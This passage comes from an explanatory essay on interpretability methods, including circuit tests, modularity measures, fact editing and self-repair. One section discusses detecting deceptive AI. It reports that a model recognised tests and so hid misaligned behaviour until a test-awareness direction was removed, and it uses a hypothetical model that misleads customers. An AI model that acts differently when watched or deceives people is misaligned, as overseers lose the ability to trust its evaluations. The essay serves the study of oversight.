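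The prefix axioms matter because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 10 per cent. With a hundred such steps, checking each one separately guarantees nothing about the whole program. Palumbo and colleagues observe that Neel Nanda and colleagues' well-known 2023 analysis of a small transformer that does modular addition offered evidence only about single steps, not whole prefixes.

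Palumbo and colleagues also tried the axioms on a transformer of their own, which decides whether any assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies a formula of ten clauses. It appears to read in the clauses and then try out assignments, of which there are only 32. The checks take little work, because a researcher only has to count violations on a test set. Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary, though perhaps not always sufficient. The axioms apply to a division the researcher has already chosen and do not help to choose one.

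### Choosing the shortest description

Among explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. An explanation is faithful enough if someone could use it to reconstruct what each component does, within a set error. Its length covers the wiring between components, what each component does, and how hard it is to relate the components to concepts that people already have.

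One of their illustrations is a model that names the animal in a picture and its colour. With ten animals and ten colours, a single entangled component might need a table of 100 combinations. Two separate components need ten entries each, plus a rule for combining them, so dividing the model in two is better even though both descriptions cover the same behaviour.

A shorter description is not always easier to understand, since its components may be strange. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a new division as an improvement only if it shortens the description of the wiring and components enough to outweigh any added difficulty of interpretation. They admit that this difficulty depends on the reader and has no universal measure.

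Their proposal makes the choice of division less arbitrary, but the choice still depends on the researcher's purpose. The researcher has to decide how much error to allow, how to measure it, and which inputs to measure it on. A person studying ordinary conversations and a person looking for rare failures could apply the same rule to the same network and get different divisions.

### What each purpose demands

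Four purposes come up repeatedly in safety work, and they need different things from a subsystem explanation.

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a behaviour | Enough of the parts to reproduce the output on the inputs in question (a sufficiency claim) | Parts that make no difference on those inputs |
| Changing it | One place where an intervention has the desired effect without too much damage (a contribution claim) | How the model ordinarily produces the behaviour |
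| Detecting it | A signal that usually accompanies the behaviour and seldom appears without it | Whether the signal is a cause or a by-product |
| Certifying its absence | Every route by which the model could produce the behaviour, on any input it might receive (an irrelevance claim about the rest) | Only what cannot contribute |

Suppose a customer-service model misleads people about refunds in 100 out of 1,000 conversations. Researchers find a direction that is active in 90 of those and in 9 of the 900 honest ones. The direction is a good detector, since it catches 90% of the misleading conversations and flags only 1% of the honest ones.

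An inactive direction is a poor guarantee that the model isn't misleading the customer, because the model does so in 10 of the 901 conversations where the direction stays inactive. Over a million conversations like these, that comes to 10,000 missed cases. The direction may also be useless for changing the behaviour, if it is only a by-product. And if it becomes active only as the model writes the misleading sentence, it can't be used to predict which questions are risky.

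### Where a fact is, and where to edit it

The clearest historical example of two purposes calling for different divisions of a network comes from research on how models store facts. By 2022 researchers had a method, causal tracing, for locating a fact such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They added noise to the model's input for the words "Eiffel Tower" until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations at one place at a time. If restoring them at a place brought "Paris" back, they concluded that the model stored or retrieved the fact there. They used these results to choose which layers to edit to make the model give a new answer, such as "Rome".

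Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using language models much smaller than today's. They found that tracing results gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit to overwrite a fact. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

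The design of a transformer makes the result less surprising, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the stream gives "Paris" a final score of 5 and "Rome" a score of 0. An edit that adds 10 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer, and it can be made in almost any layer, regardless of where "Paris" came from. An editor can therefore write the new answer somewhere other than the activations that carry the old one, which are the ones tracing identifies.

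Later work found that localization can help when the purpose is to remove a fact from a model, which is much more demanding than changing one answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared edits to components that tracing had picked out by their effect on the output with edits to components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed, and they made it harder to recover the old fact by retraining the model.

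Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch's *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) gives an example in which well-chosen edits at random locations were as effective as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

### Certifying absence

Many people who turned to interpretability for safety had the most demanding purpose in mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that looking inside models might let researchers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and characterize what dangerous knowledge a model has. The argument for looking inside is that a deceptive system can produce whatever answers its examiners want, but faking its internal processing should be much harder.

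Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once accepted this argument but now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he agrees that behavioural tests are unreliable, but thinks people hold them to a standard that interpretability also fails to meet. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and nobody has a list of a model's true mechanisms to check them against. Models also seem to contain many rare special cases and half-learned rules.

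The central difficulty is showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism. Nanda asks how much of the model someone would need to understand to do that, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, since one good example can do that, though failing to find one means little. He doesn't recommend giving up, because probes that take little compute can serve as one layer of defence among several. Even a probe that misses many cases helps if it catches some that the other layers miss. His pessimism is mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, and he is unsure what automated researchers might achieve.

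One reply suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could avoid the problem by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit it contained. The advantage is that they would not have to show that the omitted part is harmless, only that the remaining part is sufficient for useful work.

Other commenters doubted that anyone could do this soon. One estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of the small parts of models they describe. Another worried that researchers may already have missed things in what they count as understood, for instance in the exact strengths of an autoencoder's features. This commenter also worried that many individually sensible pieces might combine in unexpected ways.

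A further reply lowered the requirement. If each generation of models helps to build the next, developers may only need to know whether the overall level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. A partial account can help to detect and measure this, though the reply's author conceded that the argument depended on further assumptions.

### The turn to pragmatic goals

Later in 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks that researchers can score today and that they choose so that success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

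The leading example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is a partial account that served its purpose. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognizes a test. Nanda stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

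*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes shortcomings in the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 the team tried to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features, but in hindsight they could not say what a better score meant. They learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better. That prediction was mostly false. The team does not rule out that more ambitious work will eventually succeed. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarized Nanda's view more bluntly, writing that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

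Some researchers thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Others answered that most progress comes from modest, practical steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the use of proxy tasks itself, and calls judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric "quietly broken".

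This last complaint has some merit, because a score can improve for reasons unrelated to understanding. Proxy tasks suit prediction, control and detection, where researchers can count successes, but they are poorly suited to certification. A team can plant a hidden behaviour in a model and test whether its tools find it, but that doesn't show how many unplanted behaviours the tools have missed.

### Does pluralism excuse any explanation?

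Even if the right division depends on the purpose, Williams and colleagues do not allow a researcher to rescue a failed explanation by finding a purpose that it serves. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on the network. In the adding example, the patch makes the network output 12, not 15, whether the researcher cares only about totals, about S, or about every carried digit.

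A researcher could still cheat by choosing the purpose after seeing the results. Someone whose circuit fails to predict a model's answers might claim that it was only meant for steering. Researchers can prevent this by stating the purpose, the inputs and the acceptable error before running the experiment. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests, and suggests that stating an explanation's practical goal makes clear what to expect of it.

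Pluralism can even be the stricter view, because it does not let a result established for one use carry over automatically to another. Showing that a direction works for steering does not by itself justify relying on it in an argument that a model is safe. Under pluralism, someone who wants to certify that a behaviour is absent may divide the network into heads, directions or any other convenient parts, but the division must still cover everything that could produce the behaviour.

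## Do trained networks divide into separable parts?

Whatever its purpose, a subsystem explanation is easier to give if the network divides into separable parts. Researchers can try to measure whether a part meets Simon's condition of interacting only weakly with the rest of the network. Their results have depended heavily on what they counted as a part.

### Clusters of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked only at a network's weights. They treated each neuron as a point and each connection as a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. An algorithm then sorted the neurons into 12 groups, trying to keep the strong connections inside the groups. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how well this worked:

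n-cut = Σ_i W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the total strength of each neuron's connections, summed over the neurons in the group. A low n-cut means the groups are well insulated from one another.

In the four-room building, the links are 1 within each pair of rooms and 0.01 between the pairs. Keeping the pairs together gives an n-cut of 0.01/2.01 + 0.01/2.01, or about 0.01. Grouping room 1 with room 3 and room 2 with room 4 puts every link between groups and gives an n-cut of 2, the maximum for two groups. For 12 groups the maximum is 12, and the simplest networks in the study scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training.

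Training usually lowered the score. But any unevenness in the weights produces some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with versions whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Simple networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions. A medium-sized image classifier usually was not, unless its training combined dropout with pruning (deleting the weakest weights). Six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on the ImageNet photographs were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

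Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of side-by-side handwritten digits to give the last digit of their sum, a task where it helps to process the two halves separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled versions, than networks trained on pairs of the same digit, but their raw n-cuts were no lower.

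The n-cut doesn't measure what the network does with its inputs. A strong connection counts the same whether the neuron it comes from is always active or never active, and a cluster with only weak connections to the rest of the network might have no function that a person could name.

### Masks over weights

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started from functions instead. They also thought neurons were the wrong unit to study, because a neuron can merely pass signals along for several computations, each of which uses its own weights.

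The method freezes the weights of a trained network, then learns a mask for one sub-task. The mask keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty that favours deletion. The remaining weights are the module for that sub-task. Masks can't rescale weights, since that might change the function the network computes.

One network learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with an extra input for the operation. The masks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle. With the addition mask in place, a simple feedforward network tended to add even when the input indicated multiplication. A recurrent network, which processes its input over many steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

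In another experiment, networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adding module would have been enough for both. Csordás and colleagues deleted the weights that the mask for one sum had kept, and tested the network on both sums. The feedforward network gave these results:

| Weights deleted | Correct on a + b | Correct on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
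| Those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Those needed for c + d | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, in two nearly separate parts. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to specialize but fail to reuse what they have learned, and that whether operations share parts of a network depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

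Csordás and colleagues point out that deleting a module and testing what remains works only when the two sub-tasks use entirely different weights. Learning the mask can also mislead, because a network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks, and a search through them might find weights that can do the sub-task even though the full network does it another way.

### Double dissociation

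The double-addition result has the form of a double dissociation, which neuroscientists regard as the best evidence of separate parts. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second part does the reverse.

Showing that two abilities depend on separate parts requires finding damage that impairs the first but not the second, and other damage that does the reverse. Suppose that an injury leaves a patient unable to recognize faces but able to recognize tools. This could be because faces are harder to recognize, so that any injury would affect that ability first. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who recognizes faces but not tools makes that explanation much less likely.

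Even a double dissociation shows only that two functions depend on different parts. The functions can still be the same kind of computation. The networks used separate parts for the two sums, even though both sums are the same operation. A part can also affect a task without being specialized for it, as with the transistors that seemed to be for Donkey Kong.

### Rotating the axes

Sorting neurons into groups cannot isolate a function that depends on a direction running across many neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) therefore looked for double dissociations at three levels.

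To see how the levels differ, suppose that function A depends on a number a, function B depends on a number b, and two neurons have the activities h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b. Ablating either neuron damages both functions. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are proportional to a and b, and we can delete either one without affecting the other. Now suppose that h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, so that a = h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂. The directions that give a and b are not at right angles, so no rotation will separate them, but a more general linear map will.

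Saha and colleagues write the map as a matrix Q, which turns the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. At the neuron level, Q may only reorder the coordinates. At the next level, it may rotate them. At the most permissive level, it may be any invertible linear map, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches space.

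They applied this to recurrent networks with 256 units. They trained Q so that a simple readout from each block could perform that block's task. Then they ran the network on new trials and, at every time step, set one block to zero, converted the result back into ordinary activations and let the network continue. They scored the outcome with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop, 0)

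An intended drop is the accuracy lost on the task that the ablated block is supposed to serve, and a collateral drop is the accuracy lost on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller of the two intended drops exceeds the larger of the two collateral drops.

For example, some of the networks saw moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. With a linear map, the average accuracies over ten networks were as follows:

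| Block ablated | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Sorting neurons or rotating the axes gave scores near zero for these networks.

The last row shows that the residual block contributes to both tasks. So although the motion block is separable from the colour block, it does not fully explain how the network judges motion, and the rest of the network cannot be called irrelevant.

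### Two tasks out of eleven

In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues used networks that had each learned 11 short tasks. They tried to separate Anti, in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, from DM1, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which is never negative, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. In 2019, Yang and colleagues had found clusters of specialized units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

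| Parts | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A score of 0.00 means that the worst collateral damage was at least as large as the weaker of the intended effects, not that the ablations had no effect. An automated search for better groups of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Researchers who had looked only at neurons would have wrongly concluded that these networks have no separable parts for the two tasks.

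The same networks did not separate other pairs of tasks. DM1 also has a version with a delay between the stimuli and a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. For these pairs, which share most of their computation, even the best linear maps scored no higher than 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. So whether a network is modular may depend on which two functions someone wants to separate.

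The index also covers only the two tasks in a pair, so a score of 0.47 would not show whether ablating the Anti block ruins several of the other nine tasks.

### Could the map find separation too easily?

Each level allows every map that the stricter levels allow, so moving to a looser level cannot lower the best possible score. A linear map over 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, and Saha and colleagues chose them to separate the blocks. They also saved the version from training that scored best on a stand-in for the index. One possible concern is that such a search would succeed on any network.

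The controls make this unlikely. On the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps that stretched space by the same amounts scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The same search also failed to separate related tasks. These results suggest that a map can find a separation only if the network contains one.

These controls do not show that the network itself is organized around the blocks. The map shows whether some division separates two functions, but the researcher has to name both in advance, and the map would not have led the researcher to look for Anti and DM1.

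### Separate information or separate use

Saha and colleagues also studied image classifiers and language models, but the evidence there is weaker. They say in the abstract that these functions dissociate under ablation, but their experiments measured retrieval. For the image models, they combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles, learned one subspace for content and another for style, and checked which images lay closest together in each. In the transformer Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 when they used rotation and about 1, meaning no separation, when they sorted neurons. ResNet classifiers showed little separation with any kind of map.

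For language models, the two properties were sentence structure and meaning. Sorting neurons worked poorly, while rotations and linear maps worked much better. The separation did not clearly grow or shrink with size across models of 160 million, 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

Retrieval shows that the information about two properties is separable but, like a probe, does not show that the model uses the information that way. For example, in Saha and colleagues' own recurrent networks, a single direction accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in motion strength, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

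The limit on stretching is also loose in places. Some of the maps for images stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, which could make a signal too faint for the model to use dominate the comparison. Shuffled labels gave chance results here too, so the signals are real, but only an ablation would show whether the model uses them. Saha and colleagues name an ablation as the natural next step.

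### Dividing the parameters

All of these methods except the weight masks need someone to choose the units or the functions, and the masks need a sub-task. Parameter decomposition tries to discover the parts without either. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's parameters as one long vector and look for a set of vectors that add up to it. They want the set to have three properties:

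- Faithfulness: the components sum to the original parameters.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible.

They give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be stored across neurons in several layers, but on their view it is still one vector in parameter space. Deleting that vector should change the output when the fact is needed and not otherwise. They tested their method on three toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, including one with superposition, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

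Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model. Their work, most of it done at the interpretability company Goodfire, splits each weight matrix W into many simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction V from the activations and writes along one direction U. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token. Training pushes these estimates down while requiring the model's output to stay about the same when the subcomponents marked as unimportant are removed.

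The removal test is stricter than the usual one because the output must stay the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is removed, wholly or partly. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Their effects cancel, so a test that only removes both together would count them as unimportant. Removing just one changes the score, so the stricter test counts both as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

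Bushnaq and colleagues think studies using learned masks are unlikely to have found faithful subnetworks, because those studies test only the mask itself. If a weight does nothing for a task, halving it should be as harmless as removing it.

### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in active use, of which an average of 205, or 2 per cent, mattered at any one token. Varying the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original left roughly 6,500 to 7,000 in use, by a slightly different count. This differs from the autoencoders that keep splitting features as their dictionaries grow. It is some evidence that the number of parts depends on the network and not just on the researcher's settings.

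Most subcomponents in the attention layers spanned several heads. One helps tokens attend to recent text, and ablating it sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. Studying those heads one by one would have split a single mechanism into pieces.

But the division is far from complete. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to about 2.94, the level the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. Some combinations of the "unimportant" subcomponents also matter. A short search for damaging combinations found some that changed the predictions moderately, and a search 16 times as long found some that changed them more than half as much as deleting every weight matrix did.

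For example, after "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction both with and without the search for damaging combinations.

| Subcomponents in the explanation | Probability of "her" with the others suppressed | Probability of "her" with the others set to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
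| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six parts in the explanation pass on to the next token the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to the verb and make a pronoun likelier. The six are sufficient for the prediction, and they also work for "The lady lost". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out parts that favour other words, so the claim that nothing else matters is false. The last column is harder to interpret because it describes states that the model might never enter on its own, and Bushnaq and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to require complete robustness.

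They also edited by hand what one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. This mostly worked, though they say they picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

Bushnaq and colleagues also assume some of what their method might seem to prove, namely that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, and they train the decomposition to use few. The stable count and the strict removal test suggest that the method finds real structure, but the loss in performance means the network may also have mechanisms that do not fit this assumption.

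### Measuring interaction through degeneracy

A network can use few parts at a time even if those parts interact strongly. The 205 subcomponents used on one token, for example, might all depend on one another. Bushnaq and colleagues have some early evidence that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, but a general measure of interaction would be more useful.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) begins its proposal with the fact that many parameter settings compute the same function. For example, doubling W_V and halving W_O in an attention head doesn't change the output. A network with a lot of this freedom is called degenerate.

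To measure it, they compare the outputs of altered versions of a network with those of the original. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose average squared difference from the original is below ε. The learning coefficient

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε

describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. If k parameters matter in the ordinary way and the rest are free, V is proportional to ε^(k/2) and λ is k/2. Doubling λ therefore gives an effective number of parameters.

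The paper argues informally that modular networks should be more degenerate, and bases a method for finding modules on this. A small example shows how modularity and degeneracy could be related. Let u and v be changes to two different modules, each harmless by itself. If the modules do not interact, every combination of u and v is harmless. If each module can compensate for the other, the difference in output might be u²v², which is zero only when u or v is zero. With u and v between −1 and 1, only about 6 per cent of combinations then keep the difference below 0.0001, so the interacting modules are less degenerate than the separate ones.

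The argument also gives a reason to expect modules. According to singular learning theory, the branch of statistics behind λ, learning is biased towards more degenerate solutions. If those solutions are also more modular, training should favour weakly coupled parts even though the training objective does not explicitly reward them. However, the theory's predictions apply most directly to networks that have reached the best possible solution, which real networks seldom do. Researchers also have to choose ε, and Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues consider how to choose it an open problem.

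### Building networks that come apart

Developers could require networks to have separable parts rather than rely on training to produce them. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that current hardware encourages densely connected networks, because graphics processors exchange huge amounts of data quickly. They propose hardware with less communication between nodes and more computing power within each one.

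They argue by analogy with simpler models, such as the generalized additive model:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Some models are designed so that each input contributes to the output independently, with no interaction between inputs. These models do well on small tables of data but fail when combinations of inputs matter. Adding terms for combinations soon becomes impractical, because 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Language depends on combinations of words, so a language model without interactions would probably lose most of its usefulness.

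Milder constraints reduce performance less, at least in small networks. Seet and colleagues cite Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which penalizes connections between distant neurons and made networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance on small tasks. Filan and colleagues penalized poorly insulated clusters with little loss of accuracy, though they tested this on tiny networks that classified 7-by-7-pixel images.

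OpenAI researchers applied a similar idea to transformers by forcing most of the weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In 2025 they reported that this made the circuits for simple tasks easier to understand but made the models less capable. Using larger models reduced this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

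Even a method that needed little compute would help only with networks whose developers agreed to use it. The parts it produced also might not match the behaviours people care about. For example, a penalty on long connections can produce tidy clusters, but a single behaviour could still depend on several of them.

### Which networks the evidence covers

| Work | Units | Functions | Networks | Evidence |
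|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | Groups of neurons | None specified | Image classifiers, up to ImageNet scale | Weights only |
| Csordás and colleagues | Single weights | Arithmetic and other narrow tasks | Mostly small networks | Deletion |
| Saha and colleagues | Subspaces | Pairs of simple tasks | Recurrent networks with 256 units | Ablation |
| Saha and colleagues | Subspaces | Content and style, structure and meaning | Image models, and language models up to 1.5 billion parameters | Retrieval |
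| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | Pieces of weight matrices | Predicting ordinary text | A language model with 67 million parameters | Ablation, including damaging combinations |

The evidence against neurons and attention heads as the natural units is fairly strong, since it comes from several kinds of network and at least two methods. The evidence that subspaces or pieces of weight matrices are better units is good for small networks, but for larger ones it mostly concerns retrieval.

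The functions handled by separate parts of the network were also easy to distinguish beforehand. For example, reversing a direction has little in common with comparing two stimuli. When two tasks required mostly the same computation, the separation disappeared. Many behaviours of a capable language model probably overlap in this way, because they draw on the same knowledge of language and people.

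The largest gap in this evidence is model size. Even GPT-3, from 2020, has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. A larger model has more room to keep its functions separate, but it also has more functions that could share parts, and these experiments give little indication of which effect is stronger.

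## Can interventions miss parts or support rival explanations?

Even if a network has separable parts, an experimenter can overlook some of them. The experimenter can also accept an explanation that passes every test when a different explanation would pass too.

### Parts that cover for one another

Suppose a network switches its output on whenever its input is on. Parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output, because the other part still copies the input. Removing both keeps the output off even when the input is on. A researcher who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output can't switch on without at least one of them.

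A variant of this example adds a part C that comes on only when the input is on and A is off. The output is A OR B OR C, and the input is on throughout.

| Removed | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | on | on | off | on |
| A | – | on | on | on |
| B | on | – | off | on |
| A and B | – | – | on | on |
| A and C | – | on | – | on |
| B and C | on | – | – | on |
| A, B and C | – | – | – | off |

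Now even removing two parts at a time has no effect. Recording the parts wouldn't reveal C, because C stays off as long as A works.

Whether C belongs in the explanation depends on the question. An explanation of how the network normally produces its output can omit C, which does nothing in an ordinary run, but someone who wants to disable the output by deleting parts has to know about C. An experimenter can separate the normal mechanism from C's response to the deletions by removing A and B while holding C off, as it is in an ordinary run. The output then goes off, so A and B normally produce it without C.

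### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the first detailed studies of a language model's circuits, found both kinds of redundancy in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average margin was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

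The team worked backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, first to find the heads that affect the output directly and then to find the heads that affect those. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

1. Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
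3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups help detect the repeated name. Another group lowers the score of the right name, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. The seventh group consists of backups.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways that later researchers widely adopted. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names.

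| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone should have about the same margin as the whole model. | The margins differ by 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the original. |
| Completeness | After the same heads are removed from both, the circuit and the model should still have similar margins, whichever heads those are. | The differences were small for random sets and whole groups, but reached 3.09 for sets found by a search. |
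| Minimality | For each head, there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. | Every head changed the margin by at least 1% of the original. |

In the network with only A and B, part A alone is a faithful circuit, since the output stays on without B. But it isn't complete, because removing A from the circuit switches the output off, while removing A from the whole network does not.

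The indirect-object circuit has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test completeness on only a few. The worst difference they found was almost as large as the model's entire margin, and the sets that produced it mostly had no obvious interpretation. The circuit fails the completeness test, even though it passed for every set the team chose at random or by group.

Testing only faithfulness would have led the team to prefer a worse explanation. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's margin. But the gap between the two margins was much larger when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

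The team discovered the backups when they ablated all three name mover heads at once. They expected the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now copied the name. They added the eight most influential of these to the circuit.

The circuit also covers only attention heads, and the team left the MLP blocks running throughout. Ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the task impossible. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with MLP blocks that the explanation doesn't describe.

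### How much a network compensates

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups develop because of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. So dropout may encourage self-repair, but it isn't necessary for it.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the token the model prefers. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt later layers. Around the middle of the network,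 changes in later components restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Some of this came from later attention layers that took over, as part C does, and some came from MLP blocks that had been lowering the same score and now lowered it less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no backup is involved. It is then unclear whether the first component's contribution is 1 or 0.3.

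Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of their models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

They traced part of the effect to arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If r is the old divisor over the new one,

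change in score = (r − 1) × old score + r × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the old score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and r is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30 per cent of self-repair, and warn that the figure is rough.

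They also report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names even when the name mover heads are intact, on text more varied than the original test sentences. The backup heads therefore have ordinary uses, and they seemed to be mere backups only because the test sentences were so similar.

Self-repair does limited damage to circuit research because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when compensation hides part of their effect. Researchers may still miss heads of moderate importance, and any head whose loss the network fully compensates for on the prompts they use. Compensation was nearly complete for the name mover heads.

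### Removing parts together and widening the inputs

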